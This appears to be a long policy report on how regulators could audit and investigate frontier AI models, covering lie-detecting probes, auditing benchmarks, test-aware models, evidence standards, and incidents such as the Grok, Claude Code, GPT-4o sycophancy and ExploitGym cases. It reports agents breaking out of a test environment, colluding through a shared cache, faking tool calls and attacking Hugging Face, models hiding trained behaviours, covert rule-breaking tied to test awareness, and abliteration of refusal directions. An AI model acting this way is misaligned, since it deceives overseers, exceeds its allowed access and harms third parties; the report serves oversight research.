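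They measured success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised a probe's score by 0.13 on average, while each layer further in added 0.01 or less. A probe with access to one hidden layer scored 0.92 after training on 100 examples, compared with 0.90 for a probe without that access trained on 3,000. With one layer and 3,000 examples, the score was 0.98. The benefit varied between models, since a probe that read only the text scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral. Many of the published scores are the best of 64 attempts, selected by their results on the test set, so an auditor with one attempt should expect a somewhat lower score.

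A developer could supply the activations from that one layer without handing over the model's weights. If it averages each of the layer's 8,000 activations over a reply and stores each average in two bytes, the data for 3,000 replies comes to 48 MB. A trillion-weight model stored at one byte per weight is about 20,000 times larger.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new test, models changed their answer to a multiple-choice question because the user seemed to intend harm. The Llama probe scored 0.49 on this test and the Mistral probe 0.47, no better than chance. More training data usually made the results on new lies slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effect of an instruction to lie, which is absent when a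 model lies for another reason.

When AUROC falls from 0.99 to 0.67, the share of lies the probe catches falls even further in practice. Suppose the scores of lies and of honest replies follow bell curves of the same width, and the auditor sets the threshold to flag only 1% of honest replies. The probe then catches 83% of lies at an AUROC of 0.99 and about 4% at 0.67. If 100 of 10,000 replies are lies, it flags 83 lies and 99 honest replies at 0.99. At 0.67, it flags four lies and 99 honest replies, so nearly all the replies it flags are honest.

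The same study found a stronger case for deep access when the developer may be cheating. Using 1,500 small classifiers, it simulated a developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who received only the yes-or-no answer could not detect this at all. The raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the layer nearest the input 0.05. These classifiers took only five numbers as input, so the figures may not carry over to language models. But a developer would plausibly find it harder to fake many layers of activations than one answer. Internal access hardly helped in measuring whether a classifier treats two groups differently, because the classifier's answers already contain what the auditor needs.

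### White-box and black-box tools compared

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest comparison of auditing tools, *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a slight preference for Russia's interests. They then trained the models not to confess. An AI agent using a small Claude model investigated each model 16 times with each tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

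| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Kind of tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| A helper that writes many fragments of text for the model to continue | Black-box | 58.0% |
| A helper that makes the model write the user's side of a conversation | Black-box | 53.2% |
| A helper that writes the opening words of the model's replies | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | Black-box | 30.9% |
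| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group of models. The best white-box tools were a different kind of steering and activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, white-box tools raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they made the agent slightly less successful. Steering towards honesty did the most damage because it often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false confessions.

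Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases. One group of models criticised AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent found this bias in one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it noticed features related to AI governance, asked about them and found the bias in eight. With two of the prompting helpers, however, it found the bias in 15. In another case, a model cheated in programming tests. The autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, but the agent still failed to work out what the model was doing.

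An ordinary API may not be enough for a public body, because the three best tools require control over the raw text the model receives, including who appears to be speaking, and a chat interface may not allow this. A developer could grant this control much more easily than access to the weights. The success rates also overstate what a regulator could achieve, because it can't send a provider ten accusations in the hope that one is right. Since the agent was a small model, a stronger agent or a skilled person might have made better use of the white-box tools.

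Prompting works less well when a model gives misleading reasons for its decisions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it, by following a hidden rule. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a false rule. An AI investigator was given ten decisions from each model and had to predict others. When the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as any white-box tool.

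When explanations were missing or false, gradient-based methods, which calculate how much a small change to each fact would shift the decision, improved the predictions by three to five percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit, and neither did the logit lens, which translates the activations of a middle layer into the words the model would most likely output at that point. According to Zhong and colleagues, these tools mostly showed which facts the model had read, while gradients showed which ones affected its decision. Anthropic got a similar result when it tried to predict whether changes to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. No predictor with interpretability tools beat one that had only the transcript.

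Some of the negative results may come from poorly made test models. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 of the Pando models and found that training in the hidden rule had damaged the models' general abilities. The researchers then retrained the models by a gentler method, and the logit lens improved most on those whose general abilities recovered most. In another set of 19 models, it also worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge. These are correlations, but they suggest that interpretability might do better on an undamaged frontier model than on the models researchers usually test.

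Other flaws in the test models make interpretability look better than it is. Training a model on synthetic documents can leave obvious traces in its activations, and the AuditBench models on which white-box tools helped were trained this way. Nobody knows which kind of test model most resembles a frontier model with a real hidden fault. The comparisons therefore show which tools are worth trying, but not the error rate to expect in a real audit.

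### Models that recognise tests

The best argument for internal access is that a model may behave well because it suspects it is being tested. UK AISI could not rule this out when it measured GPT-6 Astra's attacks in a simulated network. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside evaluators now need to see a model's written reasoning and activations, and to be able to steer it. Apollo specialises in detecting deception and tests models for the leading developers, so it would benefit from such access, but it supports the argument with experiments.

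In one experiment, Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing passages that suggested it was in a test raised its rate of covert rule-breaking from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Reasoning about being tested therefore affected the model's behaviour, and an ordinary test would have made it look safer than it was. The experiment required control over the model's written reasoning, but no access to its activations or weights.

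A model may also recognise a test without writing that down. In an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview cited by Apollo Research, Anthropic used probes and a tool that puts activations into words. It found unspoken awareness of testing at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model expressed in its reasoning. Using a newer method that also puts activations into words, Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness 16% of the time. The two analyses may have used different tests, so the figures don't necessarily conflict.

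An outside auditor needs to know how often an interpretability tool raises false alarms. Suppose a tool for detecting when a model is aware of being tested flags 80% of the replies that involve such awareness and 5% of those that don't. If 2% of replies involve it, the tool will flag 6.5% of all replies. Without the false-alarm rate, the auditor can't tell whether 6.5% is close to the true rate or more than three times as high.

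Steering gives better evidence because it measures a change in behaviour. Anthropic suppressed the internal directions associated with awareness of being tested in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. Apollo Research's case depends most on this result, because only someone who can edit activations could have obtained it. But suppressing these directions might have weakened the models' caution in general. To find out, an outside team would need to repeat the experiment with random directions of the same size, and with directions for other concepts such as formality or doubt.

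When a model may suspect that it is being tested, the doubt applies mainly to reassuring results, as with low scores on hacking tests. If a model attacks a forbidden target despite suspecting a test, the finding still stands and may be more worrying. Apollo Research therefore goes too far when it says that evaluators must assume awareness distorts every black-box evaluation.

Apollo Research asks that outside evaluators get the same kinds of access the developer's own evaluators used. If the developer has a way to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, outsiders should be able to use something equivalent. The EU regulation already lets the Commission ask for employee-level access and for the ability to modify a model's state during an interaction. If the developer has already built the tools, equal access would save a small public team most of the engineering. But a team that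 uses only the developer's steering directions also inherits the developer's mistakes, so it should build at least a few of its own.

### Whether a probe reading could support a fine

A probe reading by itself doesn't show that anyone broke the law. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't prohibit particular patterns of activations. To fine a provider, the Commission would have to connect the reading to something the provider did or failed to do, such as ignoring similar warnings from its own staff. This might be easier to prove from the provider's internal emails than from the model.

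The provider could then dispute the reading. Suppose the Commission trained a probe on instructed lies and the probe flagged a model's answers about its own safety. The provider's expert could cite the fall from 0.99 to 0.67 in Goyal and colleagues' study and argue that nobody had tested the probe on this kind of statement. The expert could also train a second probe on the same examples with different random starting values. If the two probes disagreed on the disputed answers, the Commission's probe would provide little evidence.

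When American federal judges assess expert evidence, they draw on the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. They consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it errs, what standards govern its use, and whether specialists generally accept it. Probes would do well on testing and peer review but badly on error rates for a new kind of lie, and there is no agreed standard for building or calibrating them. EU courts have no such checklist, but the Commission still has to prove an infringement, and the courts can cancel or reduce a fine. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would largely avoid the problem because its fines punish a failure to cooperate, which can be proved without interpretability evidence.

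An auditor needs many cases with known answers to get a usable error rate for a probe. If the probe raises no false alarm on 300 independent honest replies, its true false-alarm rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, but those replies have to come from the same model as the disputed ones and be of the same kind. Collecting 300 honest replies is feasible, but collecting lies that a frontier model told for its own reasons is much harder, because someone has to establish that the model represented the truth and wrote something else.

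Whole audits have been tested even less. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own audit process on three models trained to sabotage the company openly and two harmless ones. A person working with an AI agent correctly flagged all three sabotaging models and neither of the harmless ones. This is encouraging, but with so few models, the true false-accusation rate could be as high as 78% and the true detection rate as low as 37% (one-sided 95% confidence bounds). Models that hide their aims would presumably be harder to catch.

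For a second team to replicate the result, the investigators would also have to preserve and share the exact version of the model, the recorded activations, the examples and the probe's code. If the weights stay with the developer, it would have to keep that version unchanged until any appeal is over. Investigators should also fix the probe and its threshold before they examine the disputed replies. Otherwise, they could try dozens of probes and present the one that happened to support their conclusion.

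A report that cites internal evidence can look convincing even when that evidence is irrelevant. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, had a small language model write reports on 60 passages from AI policy documents. In one condition, Yoo replaced each passage's interpretability results with results from a different passage. Reviewers judged 39 of those 60 reports largely correct about the passage but seriously wrong in their use of the evidence. Only three of the 39 warned that the evidence was weak. Human experts may well do better than a small language model, and these reports concerned documents, not an AI model's conduct. Still, an official who can't read the underlying measurements would have trouble noticing a similar mistake in a contractor's report.

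A contested probe reading alone probably could not support a fine today, but it could justify an information request or further tests and help investigators decide where to look. In the AuditBench case of the models that criticised AI regulation, the agent used the autoencoder only to find a subject to ask about, then obtained answers that showed the bias. A regulator could put such answers in its file and leave the autoencoder out. As evidence, steering results fall between probe readings and such answers. They are also transcripts, but the provider would object that its model never runs with edited activations, and the regulator would need the control experiments to answer that.

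### When more access would not help

AuditBench and Pando tested interpretability tools on models that the researchers had trained themselves, with complete access and full knowledge of the models' secrets. No law could give a regulator more than that, so lack of access does not explain why the tools failed. Nor does it explain why the probes fell to 0.67 on new kinds of lie. A regulator that obtained a frontier model's weights would face the same problems on a much larger model, probably with fewer specialists.

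Limited access restricts what outsiders can learn about models that recognise when they are being tested. Developers have run the relevant experiments on their own models, but outsiders can't repeat them unless they can read and edit the models' reasoning or activations. Some of the most productive tools require less access, such as control over the raw text a model receives. Developers could provide either kind of access while keeping the weights on their own machines.

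Because the science is immature, a public body could measure the error rates of its audits before it has a case. It could plant known faults in open-weight models, have one team audit them without knowing which models are faulty, and publish how often the team is wrong. UK AISI has already run a small exercise of this kind on sandbagging. A regulator that waited for a dispute to measure its error rates would have to defend them against a provider with more interpretability researchers.

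## Failures that came from the system around the model

Several of the best-documented AI failures of 2025 and 2026 began in the software around the model. Old instructions set off one, and a shared software cache made another possible. In such cases, an investigator needs records of what that software did, and a copy of the weights may add little.

### From the weights to the deployed system

A message to a chatbot passes through a lot of software before and after it reaches the model. A filter may check it for harmful requests, and a router may choose which of several models will answer. Other software assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives. This includes the developer's system instructions, the conversation so far, notes saved from earlier conversations (the product's memory) and any documents retrieved by search. The model may be a compressed variant, and the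 sampling settings affect which words it produces. If it can use tools, agent software carries out its commands and returns the results. Another filter may check the answer, and monitoring software keeps a record or alerts staff. Developers update all these parts often, and can do so without changing the weights.

The software around a model can greatly affect its results even when nothing is broken. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. A harness presents each game to the model and carries out its moves. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's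 hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, which OpenAI calls compaction.

Those were the best scores with each harness, at different settings for how much the model reasons. With both harnesses at the same low setting, the gap was much wider, 17.5% against 98.0%. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in an older model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI naturally prefers settings that favour its models, but ARC Prize measured Astra's gap itself and now reports both kinds of score.

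It is easy to confuse what comes from the model with what comes from the system around it. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison was between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%.

A regulator that ran Astra's weights with its own simple software could badly underestimate the model, even if it served the model correctly. To judge the product, it would need the developer's harness or a good imitation. Unlike ARC Prize, a regulator with the weights could read the reasoning that OpenAI hides from outside testers.

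### Grok's changed instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, blamed changed instructions for three failures of its chatbot Grok in 2025. In February, Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said a rogue employee had made an unapproved change to its system instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025). In May, Grok repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes the company's statement that someone had changed the instructions without authorization at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish its system instructions from then on.

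In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update to other code had unexpectedly brought back old instructions, which remained live for 16 hours. xAI found the harmful lines through ablation, removing parts of the instructions to see whether Grok's behaviour changed. One line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human.

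An ablation that removes one line at a time from ten lines of instructions needs only 11 sets of tests, including one with all the lines in place. But if either of two lines is enough to cause the behaviour, removing one changes nothing, so the investigator also has to try lines alone and in combination. Testing every combination of ten lines would take 1,024 sets. An investigator could run these tests through an API that allows changes to the system instructions, as long as the tests include the posts Grok was answering. The weights could easily have looked normal if they were tested without the old instructions.

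The model may still have contributed. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, pointed out in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models initially learn from unfiltered online data. Giving the same instructions to other companies' models would help show how much Grok's own training mattered. The explanation comes from xAI, which had reason to prefer a cause that was easy to remove. An outsider could check part of it by comparing hashes of the weights files that the servers loaded before and after the update. Matching hashes would mean the weights had not changed.

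An investigator would need the code's version history and staff access logs to learn who made the unauthorized changes. Published instructions are useful only if they match the text the model receives, and the July update apparently added instructions from elsewhere in the code.

### A decline that the API did not show

Three changes made Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, worse in the spring of 2026. In March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make responses faster, and users soon reported that the tool felt less intelligent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. Another change was supposed to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful (Willison, 2026). In April, Anthropic added an instruction to be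 less wordy, which hurt code quality.

Anthropic said its API was unaffected. A regulator that tested Claude through the API during those weeks would have missed the problem, and so would one that ran its own copy of the weights. Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were using different builds of the tool, and that the company's test suite was too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. A drop that small is hard to measure anyway. If a success rate falls from 70% to 67%, a tester needs roughly 3,700 independent attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

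One user, Stella Laurenzo, found signs of the decline without access to the model's internals. She analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, and saw that Claude had gone from researching a problem before editing code to making edits first. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, but it closely matches the symptoms she described.

### How outsiders investigated the Hugging Face breach

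In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they installed software from a shared repository, Artifactory. Some agents noticed traces of others in its cache and began leaving messages there. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

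The tests encouraged cheating. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. The agents soon worked out how to generate the "flags" that prove success, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not included such a check. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had also switched off its hacking filters for the tests, which METR thought would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. OpenAI (2026) likewise mentions reduced safeguards and vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure.

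The system around the model does not fully explain the attack, because agents joined it even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that METR calls HPIM, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. This does not show that HPIM agents were more likely to join, since the report does not say how many agents OpenAI launched with each model.

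Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, which covered:

- the models involved and whether OpenAI intended them for release
- the agents' instructions
- the sequence of their actions
- their reasoning
- whether they concealed what they did
- whether they collaborated
- whether ExploitGym contributed to the behaviour

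OpenAI planned a two-day visit but invited the researchers back twice to fill gaps in the data, for a total of six days. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for more data, but they could not query HPIM or search OpenAI's systems directly.

The researchers' findings came mostly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts selected for signs of the intrusion, which could easily have left out agents that used the board without joining the attack. OpenAI later searched for every ExploitGym transcript that mentioned the board and supplied 1,196, some of which the researchers already had. To check how complete the set was, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that posted each one. They estimated that they had slightly more than 90% of the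 agents' activity on the board.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged three million tokens, or 2.25 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about a century of full-time work to read them all. The researchers used AI agents instead, at a cost of about $400,000 in free API credits. OpenAI also raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million, which would cut the time to process a collection of that size once from over an hour and a half to ten minutes. A public body would need to budget for this kind of analysis or require the developer to provide it.

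Most of the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. It made errors that the researchers did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. The researchers saw no evidence that Sol lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had. A regulator could reduce this risk by using another company's model or an open-weight one.

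The records were vulnerable to tampering. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, in which the command an agent appeared to run was not the one it ran. All the successful fakes METR found were small experiments. But agents had gained administrator rights over the machines running Artifactory by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the message board, so METR could not rule out that some had edited the board. Investigators could rely more on logs stored where agents cannot change them.

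The agreed scope excluded whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, although METR stated that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in its report. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, some readers praised the researchers but objected to OpenAI's control over the text, the small team and the lack of experiments on the main model. In the weeks before, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR had itself urged companies to investigate the causes of such behaviour in training.

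Access to HPIM would have helped with some of the excluded questions. Investigators could have rerun the agents with only solvable tasks, or after telling them that nobody would check their transcripts, and compared how many tried to break out. OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, so its own researchers could not use it either. A regulator with legal powers could require OpenAI to run the model again under the regulator's control. Taking a copy would be a poor alternative, because the government would have to contain a model whose agents had already broken out of OpenAI's test environment.

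OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. But the breach did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Goyal and colleagues explain that the law's definition of a critical safety incident leaves out catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour during an evaluation. A regulator that relied on such a law might learn of a similar breach only after important records had disappeared.

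### GPT-4o, where the weights changed

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. This time the fault was at least partly in the weights, because the update involved new training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

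The update's results on OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update. Three days after completing the release, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Comparing checkpoints, the saved versions of a model's weights, could have caught the problem if someone had looked for flattery. A tester could give the old and new versions the same 1,000 messages in which users propose bad ideas, and have raters pick the more flattering reply without knowing which version wrote it. If the two were equally flattering, raters would pick the new version about 500 times, and more than about 531 picks would be unlikely by chance. This test needs only API access to both versions. OpenAI had in effect already compared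 them, but by asking which one users preferred.

Subtracting the old weights from the new ones would probably have been less useful. Training can change billions of weights slightly, and the largest changes may not be the ones that cause flattery. An investigator who already suspected flattery could look for a direction in the activations that separates flattering replies from candid ones, and measure whether the new version moves further along it. But it would be simpler to test the model's replies for flattery.

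Finding the cause would take more than two checkpoints. OpenAI named three of the changes it had combined, involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, and said each had looked beneficial on its own. To see how the three interacted, an investigator would have to train eight versions of the model, one for each combination. That would require the training data, the reward signals and a lot of computing power.

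The system around the model also affected how much harm the flattery did. OpenAI found that user memory made the flattery worse in some cases, so tests on new accounts could have understated it. The company reduced much of the damage by changing the system instructions before it restored the old version of the model.

### Matching the evidence to the incident

To help investigators decide what to collect, *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks evidence by how quickly it disappears. Activations disappear first, often within a single request, followed by the assembled context and network traffic. Logs, document stores and records of agents' actions last longer if somebody saves them. Weights and training data are the most stable, but usually only the developer has them.

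A regulator's first order after an incident should therefore cover the context, the logs and the state of any document store. It can initially require the developer to keep the exact version of the weights and record its hash. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, but a general-purpose chatbot may not count as high-risk.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate their method with an invented case in which a financial assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm using the assistant has its logs and document store, and can show that a suspicious document alone does not reproduce the behaviour. The model's provider traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples. The regulator has only the assistant's answers, and then learns that the provider has updated the model. The two researchers therefore want a verifiable, dated record that links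 each answer to the exact model, settings and documents behind it. The EU's power to request access to hosting infrastructure could also put a real regulator in a stronger position than the one in their example.

They acknowledge that nobody has tested their method on a body of real investigations. The table applies the method's logic to the cases above and to some other kinds of incident.

| Incident | Evidence needed most | What weights would add |
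|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions, as with Grok | Full context, code history, staff access logs | Little beyond a check that the model stayed the same |
| Changes to a product, as with Claude Code | Session files, release history, the exact public build | Little |
| Agents breaking out, as at Hugging Face | Transcripts with reasoning, messages, network logs | A chance to rerun the agents under other conditions |
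| A bad training update, as with GPT-4o | Both versions, reward signals, training data | A comparison of internals, if behaviour leaves doubt |
| A corrupted document store | A dated copy of the store, retrieval logs | A way to test whether the model alone misbehaves |
| Poisoned training data or a planted trigger | Training data and its history | A search for the trigger, with no guarantee of finding it |
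| A stolen or altered model | Both weights files, access logs | The main evidence |

### When the weights are the better object of study

If a model's weights are stolen, a regulator that wants to know what the thief can now do should study the model without the developer's filters, and how further training could add to its capabilities.

Weights can also show whether a suspect model is a stolen copy. A hash will match only if the thief has changed nothing. Otherwise, investigators can write corresponding weight tables from the two models as lists, a and b, and calculate their cosine similarity, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖). A lightly fine-tuned copy should score close to 1, while two unrelated lists of 64 million weights would typically score within about 0.0001 of zero. A careful thief can reorder the units within a layer without changing the model's answers, so investigators may have to match the units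 first. The method also misses a model trained on the original's answers, since its weights would be different. Investigators still need access and network logs to work out who took the file.

Weights are similarly informative when someone has removed a model's safeguards. A common form of abliteration replaces each relevant weight table W with W − rrᵀW, where r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. Every column of the difference between the old and new tables is a multiple of r, so comparing them reveals both the edit and the direction. An adapter also leaves a recognisable pattern, because every column of the change it makes to a table is a combination of the same few columns, such as 16. Rounding blurs these patterns slightly, and full fine-tuning may leave none. With an open-weight model, investigators can often download both versions, but they would still have to run the altered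 one to learn how dangerous it is.

When weights are released openly, a regulator has no single deployed system to examine, because each user chooses the instructions, tools and filters. The regulator should therefore test the weights with several harnesses, including the best it can build. OpenAI was able to replace the faulty version of GPT-4o in about a day, but a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, so the regulator should run these tests before release.

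## Inspecting weights that stay with the developer

A regulator can in principle rerun a rogue agent, or fine-tune or steer a closed model, on the developer's machines, as long as it can trust what the developer shows it. Three proposals from 2026 set out how deep this access should be and what could go wrong.

### Levels of access and levels of confidence

Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, each covering access to the model, information about it and time. At Access Level 1 (AL1), evaluators can query the model, including helpful-only versions and earlier checkpoints, read its written reasoning, and switch its filters on and off. They also get the system prompt, a list of safety measures and at least 20 business days. AL2 adds token probabilities, the filters' responses and fine-tuning on any examples the evaluators choose. AL3 adds all activations and gradients, training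 with an objective of the evaluators' own design, a detailed breakdown of the training data, the developer's full internal test reports, and more than 20 business days.

They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for models with significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for cases like a release that depends on the results. They also match the levels to three standards in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining the term, so the match is their own interpretation. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers today, but as of January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box access on a closed model. They relied on public information, so they could have missed confidential trials.

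*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion about a company.

| Level | Typical access | Duration | Rough cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Black-box access with token scores and written reasoning; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Now |
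| AAL-2 | Grey-box access; records of computing use; staff interviews | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | The same, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

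The costs are very uncertain, and the 2027 dates assume that significant investment starts soon. Some of the paper's many authors work for organisations that evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would gain work from such audits. Even so, the costs look affordable, since a $1 million AAL-2 audit would take about 7% of CAISI's $15 million.

Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can reveal carelessness but are unlikely to catch deliberate deception. A regulator investigating a possible breach has more reason to suspect deception than an auditor the company invited, so the regulator may need the higher levels of assurance that nobody can yet provide.

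### The security risks of each kind of access

Deeper access also creates more opportunities for theft and for carelessness by evaluators. Hurel and colleagues use a matrix to rate how much each type of access contributes to each security risk. "High" means an attack would be significantly harder without that access, "medium" means the access noticeably helps the attacker, and "low" means it helps a little. The table shows four of the matrix's eight rows and five of its eight columns.

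| Access to | Theft of the model | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low | Medium |
| Internals, reading only | High | Not applicable | Medium | High | Not applicable |
| Internals, with changes | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

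The matrix draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including some from frontier developers. The Google-supported study describes the ratings as indicative. A regulator would need to adapt them because the study does not cover access by government regulators.

For example, the row for reading internals covers both weights and activations. Someone who can read all the weights can copy the model, but "high" overstates the risk of theft from sharing activations from a few layers, which are not enough to copy it. Similarly, tampering is a serious danger if an evaluator's changes reach the model that customers use, but a developer can prevent this by applying the changes to a temporary copy and deleting it afterwards.

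In the study's clearest example of accidental exposure, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the full model ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

To prevent theft and reverse engineering, Hurel and colleagues recommend logging sessions and having developers review evaluators' query patterns. These controls suit a contractor whom the developer has invited, but they would cause trouble for a regulator investigating that developer.

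### A remote interface to the model's internals

With a remote interface, the regulator sends an input and instructions, such as to return the activations at layer 40 or add a direction at layer 20. The developer's server runs the model, carries out the instructions and sends back the results. Tlaie and Farrell use the term "de facto white-box" for access that lets evaluators run any process they like on a model without copying its weights.

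The developer has to supply the chips and suitable serving software. Ordinary serving software merges steps to save time and discards activations, so the developer would probably need to run a separate, slower server. The regulator still has to provide interpretability specialists, labelled examples and control experiments.

The two sides also have to agree on what leaves the server. If a layer produces 8,000 activations per token, at two bytes each, a transcript of 200,000 tokens yields 3.2 GB from that layer alone. The server could instead apply the regulator's probe and return one score per token, which would take 0.4 MB. But the regulator would then have to upload the probe, and the developer could work out what it detects.

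Developers have a legitimate reason to limit the results that evaluators receive. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could use token probabilities to infer details of a model's architecture. For example, if the last layer multiplies a list of 8,000 activations by a fixed matrix to score 100,000 tokens, the lists of scores span at most 8,000 dimensions. An evaluator who collects 10,000 complete lists can calculate how many dimensions they span, and so learn the model's width (the number of activations in the list).

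A tester who also receives h can solve for U, which contains 800 million weights, only 0.08% of a trillion-weight model. Deeper tables are harder to recover because nonlinear functions separate them. The developer can make solving for U harder by rounding the scores or returning only the highest few.

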